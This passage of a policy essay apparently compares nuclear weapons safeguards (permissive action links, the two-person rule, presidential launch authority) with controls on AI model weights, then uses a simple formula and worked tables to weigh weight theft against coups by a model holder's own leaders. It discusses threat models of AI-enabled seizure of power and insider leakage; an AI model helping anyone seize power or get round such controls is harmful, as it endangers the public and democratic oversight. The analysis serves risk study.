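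Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible aims, each harder than the last:

- stop a single disturbed person;
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis;
- make a weapon useless to a group or country that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a disturbed person and would deter unauthorised use by troops. He didn't think they could fully achieve the last aim unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

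Locks have improved since then. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, reports that a modern weapon disables itself permanently after too many wrong codes. The military at first resented the suggestion that it couldn't be trusted and feared that locks would make weapons less reliable. Generals eventually accepted the locks because they could put locked weapons near the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Even so, half the locks were still mechanical combination locks in 1981. Staff at AI companies may similarly accept strict controls more readily if the controls also let them do something that was previously too dangerous.

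Under the two-person rule, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice a mistake by the other (Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*). An officer or thief therefore needs an accomplice to misuse or steal a weapon. Knowing the task matters for AI too, because a second person can't check a change to a model without understanding it.

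A lock on a nuclear weapon doesn't restrain whoever has the code, so the important choice was which level of command would hold it. Wiesner noted that officials at any level could, even the officer guarding the weapon, who could then use it as readily as before the lock was installed.

### Why the locks don't restrain the president

The Department of Defense requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. The president decides what counts as authorised, so controls against unauthorised use can't restrain him.

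Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to drop another atomic bomb on Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948, when officials wanted to give the armed forces custody of the weapons, Truman said he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. The National Security Council made presidential control formal policy that September.

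Later presidents loosened their control over nuclear weapons and then tightened it again. In 1959 Eisenhower let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they couldn't reach him in time. Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised those orders, and the last formal advance authority seems to have ended in 1992. Removing these powers made it harder for a commander to start a nuclear war alone, but left the decision more completely with the president.

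The US president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. The defence secretary doesn't confirm the order either (Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*). Once the president has proved his identity, the command centre sends the forces the order and the codes to unlock the weapons.

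The voting system for land-based missiles protects well against a rogue crew but poorly against a reckless president, which shows whom its designers wanted to restrain. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and votes from two crews are enough to launch. One rogue crew can't launch alone, but three crews can't block an order by refusing. If each crew independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the launch would still go ahead 81 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent if it needed four votes.

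There are some human checks. Officers must refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, who once commanded America's nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president asked for a strike when there was no crisis, senior officers would question him and bring in others. But launch crews would know almost nothing about why an order had come. In a war, even senior officers would find it harder to say that an order was illegal.

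Senior officials have also improvised checks on the president's power to order a nuclear launch. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any launch order with him or with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, asked to be called about any such order. Officers had no obligation to follow either instruction. A company can't claim to have restrained its chief executive if its staff would have to improvise in the same way.

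The Soviet Union declined America's offer of technology for locking nuclear weapons in 1971. It relied on the military, the KGB and a political officer to watch one another, according to Bellovin. Separate chains of command make a plot by officers harder, but all three ultimately answered to the same party leadership.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Fuchs, Hall and Khan stole designs, so the recipients still had to make the materials and build the machines. Stolen weights are a finished product that can be copied perfectly, so the estimate of one to two years applies better to stolen algorithmic ideas than to stolen weights. Only a state without large data centres would be in a position like Iran's in 1987, and even that state could run some copies with a few chips.

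The locks used on nuclear weapons are also hard to adapt to model weights. A thief who steals a locked bomb still lacks the code, but someone who copies unencrypted weights can use them without following any of the company's approval rules.

Nuclear weapons differ from AI most in what a leader can do with them at home. A leader can't use a nuclear weapon to track dissidents, find loopholes in a constitution or replace officials who refuse orders, and using one on their own country would destroy what they wanted to rule. American presidents have had sole launch authority for decades without using it to stay in power, but this is weak evidence that sole control of a very capable AI system would be safe.

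A nuclear launch is also impossible to hide, whereas a chief executive could spend months using a model to plan a coup before anyone outside the company noticed. AI systems therefore need more checks before and during use than nuclear weapons do.

The main argument for giving the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is speed. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, which might leave him less than ten minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service notes that even critics of sole authority accept that he couldn't consult Congress during such an attack, but they argue that he would have time to do so before striking first in less extreme circumstances. Bills introduced in 2025 would restrict first use. Copying a frontier model or removing its safeguards is almost never that urgent. Defending against a fast cyberattack might be, but a company could approve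 limited responses in advance without giving one person unrestricted control of the model.

Promises to share control of nuclear weapons can also fail if they can't be enforced. In 1943 America and Britain agreed never to use atomic weapons against other countries without each other's consent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended that arrangement, and Britain had no way to enforce it. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee asked President Truman in 1950 for a written commitment to consult Britain, Truman would say only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. If Britain had held part of a cryptographic key needed to use the bombs, its share of control would have been harder to take away, though America could still have built new bombs that didn't need the key.

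## A calculation across scenarios

Securing model weights makes it harder for a thief to seize power with a stolen model, but may make it easier for leaders of the organization that holds the model to do so. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, warns of coups by the people who control such systems and notes that insiders or third parties who copied a system could also enable a coup. A simple formula shows how the two dangers trade off.

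Take a fixed period, such as the next five years, and let

- t be the chance that somebody steals the weights;
- a be the chance that a thief who has the weights seizes power with them;
- h be the chance that the holder's own leaders seize power.

The chance that a thief seizes power is t × a. If both dangers are small and separate, the total risk is about

t·a + h.

(This double-counts the cases where both happen, but if each risk is 2 per cent, the error is only 0.04 percentage points.) Security reduces the total risk when the fall in t, multiplied by a, is larger than any rise in h.

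### Three cases

All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose security cuts t from 40 to 10 per cent, and a is 5 per cent. The chance that a thief seizes power falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent, a benefit of 1.5 percentage points. The change in the total then depends on h.

| What security does to the holder | h | Total risk | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes misuse slightly easier | 2% → 3% | 4% → 3.5% | Falls 0.5 points |
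| Gives the holder a much longer lead | 2% → 5% | 4% → 5.5% | Rises 1.5 points |
| Binds the leaders as well as outsiders | 2% → 1% | 4% → 1.5% | Falls 2.5 points |

The break-even value of a is the rise in h divided by the fall in t. If h rises by 1 point, security reduces the total risk as long as a is above 1/30, or about 3.3 per cent. If h rises by 3 points, a must be above 10 per cent. If h falls, security reduces the total risk even if no thief could seize power.

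### How much can preventing theft raise h?

A theft restrains the holder only if the model reaches someone who then obstructs the holder. Suppose every theft did this so effectively that the holder's leaders could seize power only if nobody stole the weights. Security raises the chance of no theft from 60 to 90 per cent, so h would rise by half, from 2 to 3 per cent.

Preventing theft could, by itself, add at most that much to h. The real effect is probably much smaller, because few thieves would protect the people a leader threatens. If theft gave the leader an excuse for emergency powers, preventing it would reduce both dangers.

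For h to rise from 2 to 5 per cent, something else has to change too. The company might stop selling access to the model, which would end distillation and lengthen its lead, or it might let fewer employees see how colleagues use the model. Companies may describe these changes as security measures, but they can make theft much harder without making either one. So the case in which security increases the total risk depends mostly on how the company secures the weights.

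### Changing the holder

A 50 per cent increase in h matters more when h starts higher, because it adds 1 percentage point to an h of 2 per cent but 5 points to an h of 10 per cent. With the other inputs unchanged, the break-even starting value of h is 3 per cent. Above that, preventing theft could increase the total risk, but only if theft would have stopped the holder.

The starting value depends on who holds the weights and who can say no to them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, argues that the rulers of autocratic countries such as China and Russia have already taken at least half the steps to total control. He thinks a very carefully designed single American project could carry less risk of a coup than today's lightly regulated companies, and that several well-regulated projects could carry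 even less.

Securing the weights is therefore most likely to increase the risk of concentrated power when an autocracy holds them. Its h is high, and a could be lower because the thief might be a democratic country's intelligence agency. The same security measures could reduce the risk at a company with a strong board.

Controls that bind leaders also matter more when h is high. If h is 10 per cent, halving it lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, more than three times the reduction from the cut in theft.

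### Changing the lead

Suppose that each month of exclusive access gives the holder's leaders another 0.25 per cent chance of seizing power, and that any theft of the weights happens on the first day and ends exclusive access completely. The next table shows how the result depends on how long exclusive access would last without a theft.

| Exclusive access without theft | h before security | h after security | Change in total risk |
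|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0.75% | 1.1% | Falls 1.1 points |
| 12 months | 1.8% | 2.7% | Falls 0.6 points |
| 20 months | 3% | 4.5% | None |
| 36 months | 5.4% | 8.1% | Rises 1.2 points |

These assumptions exaggerate how well theft restrains a model's holder. Even so, they imply that securing the weights reduces the risk of concentrated power when the holder's lead is about five months, and increases it when the lead is three years. Claude Mythos Preview preceded a comparable open model by five months.

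But the table keeps a at 5 per cent throughout, and a model three years ahead of everyone else's would also be more useful to a thief. If a grew in proportion to the lead, a longer lead would increase the benefit and the harm of security equally, so it would never change which was larger. The answer would then depend on whether a thief or the holder was more dangerous with the same model.

### Changing the number of rivals

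Suppose three companies have equally good models, and each has a 40 per cent chance of losing its weights to theft. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. If all three companies improve their security and cut their own chances to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one theft falls to 27 per cent. With *a* at 5 per cent, this fall reduces the total risk by about 2.6 percentage points. To cancel that benefit, the leaders of each company would have to become about 0.85 points more likely to seize power. Such an increase seems unlikely, because each company still has two rivals with comparable models.

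The thief would also face those rivals, so a might be lower. If a were 2.5 per cent, the benefit would be 1.3 points. If only one of the three companies improved its security, the chance of at least one theft would still be 68 per cent, and the benefit at the original value of a would be about 0.5 points. Security is therefore least likely to increase the risk when several companies are close together, but it reduces the risk much less if only one of them adopts it.

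### Changing the thief

Some thieves are more likely than others to seize power, and those least likely to do so are probably the easiest to stop. Suppose the 40 per cent chance of theft is split equally between a powerful state, which would have a 9 per cent chance of seizing power after the theft, and criminals, who would have a 1 per cent chance. The average chance of seizing power after a theft is still 5 per cent. Security that cuts the criminals' chance of theft from 20 to 5 per cent, but doesn't affect the state's, reduces the total risk by 0.15 percentage points. The same cut in the state's chance of theft reduces it by 1.35 percentage points.

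This is a serious problem for measures that keep out everyone except the best intelligence agencies, because even a small rise in h would outweigh the measures' benefit. Forethought similarly thinks that merging Western AI projects might do more to keep out weaker thieves than to stop China.

### What experts have estimated

No published survey appears to include expert estimates of t, a and h as defined here. Some estimates of related risks exist, but they mostly concern t and h. There seems to be no published figure for a, the chance that a thief seizes power.

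*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, describes China stealing the leading American company's best model in early 2027. This is one step in a story, so it doesn't give a probability. Dean also polled security professionals at workshops on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He reports a strong consensus that one would, and takes this as a sign that current security is far from good enough to stop a state. If he is right, 40 per cent may be too low a starting value for t, and a higher value would make effective security more valuable. For example, cutting t from 90 to 10 per cent would reduce the total risk by 4 points, enough to outweigh a 3-point rise in h.

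Reducing t to 10 per cent would be hard, though. Dean counts a company as secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95 per cent chance of withstanding an attempt lasting less than two months. An attacker who made six independent attempts in a year would still have a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Dean also assumes that about 0.5 per cent of an American company's key staff are leaking secrets to a rival state. At that rate, a group of 1,000 people with access to the weights would almost certainly include a leaker, while a group of 20 would have a just under 10 per cent chance of including one. Cutting access can therefore lower t substantially, but it can also raise h by removing witnesses.

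Davidson gives the closest estimate of h. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast of a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, he guesses that the United States has about a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, compared with around 2 per cent from existing political trends without AI. If the 10 per cent risk were spread evenly, it would be about 1.7 per cent every five years, close to the 2 per cent in the worked cases. But Davidson expects AI to advance quickly, so the risk could be concentrated in a few years.

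He told AXRP that his 10 per cent was "very made up". He described two uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40 per cent, which multiply to 16 per cent. He added that the figure should perhaps be higher because either a company or the president might attempt a coup. The estimate is a guess by one person who has spent much of his time studying this danger.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put a broader question to 272 AI experts in late 2025, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Those who rated power centralisation gave it, on average, an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8 per cent). Their average estimate fell to 11 per cent when they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

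Using 18 per cent as h would be wrong because the category includes economic inequality as well as political power, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic. The experts also considered precautions in general, so the fall to 11 per cent doesn't show the effect of weight security.

Forethought says the biggest risks of an AI-enabled coup come from the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Most of these people would be insiders rather than thieves, which suggests that h is larger than t·a. But this ranking covers only coups, and a foreign state might not need a coup to dominate other countries with stolen weights.

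Barnett and Scher rate whole scenarios. They give a secure American national project a low risk of misuse but a high risk of bad lock-in, which includes a lasting global dictatorship. They give lightly regulated private development, where they expect rivals to steal models, a high risk of misuse and a medium risk of lock-in. The national project would also put AI development under one government and seek dominance over other countries, so security may not be the reason for its higher lock-in rating, even though the ratings resemble the trade-off in the formula. Barnett and Scher also list strong security among the factors that reduce the risks they worry about.

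Researchers could get better inputs by asking experts to estimate them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to do this for other AI risks. The same experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for every input in a model, under a procedure meant to reduce overconfidence. For weight security, it would be most useful to ask how much a particular set of controls changes h, since that change most affects whether the total risk rises or falls.

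### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every seizure of power as equally bad. If h rises from 2 to 3 per cent, security reduces expected harm unless a seizure by the holder is more than 1.5 times as bad as one by a thief. If h rises from 2 to 5 per cent, security increases expected harm unless a seizure by a thief is more than twice as bad as one by the holder.

Either outcome could deserve more weight. Davidson told AXRP that a democratic America would probably not dominate the world completely even if it led in AI, partly because its companies would compete to sell AI services abroad. A dictator could force them to charge foreigners as much as possible, so a coup in the leading country might be worse than one elsewhere. But if a dictatorship steals the weights, its victory could also be permanent. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, Davidson said that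 rule by one person would be much worse than rule by ten, who would have more room to compromise. He also said that a ruler's competence and tolerance of other views matter.

The formula also leaves out the race between developers. Either theft or better security could make that race more dangerous, so including it could strengthen or weaken the case for security. In the contest model described earlier, cutting the chance of theft from 40 to 10 per cent makes each side work 50 per cent harder.

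Finally, a thief who couldn't seize power might still help someone make a biological weapon or shut down hospitals. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21 per cent, slightly above their figure for power centralisation. Suppose a thief had a 5 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, as well as a 5 per cent chance of seizing power, and that the two were equally bad. The benefit of security would double to 3 points, just enough to cancel the harm if h rises to 5 per cent. A full account would also include disasters caused by the holder, and any harm from slower safety research or keeping useful models from the public.
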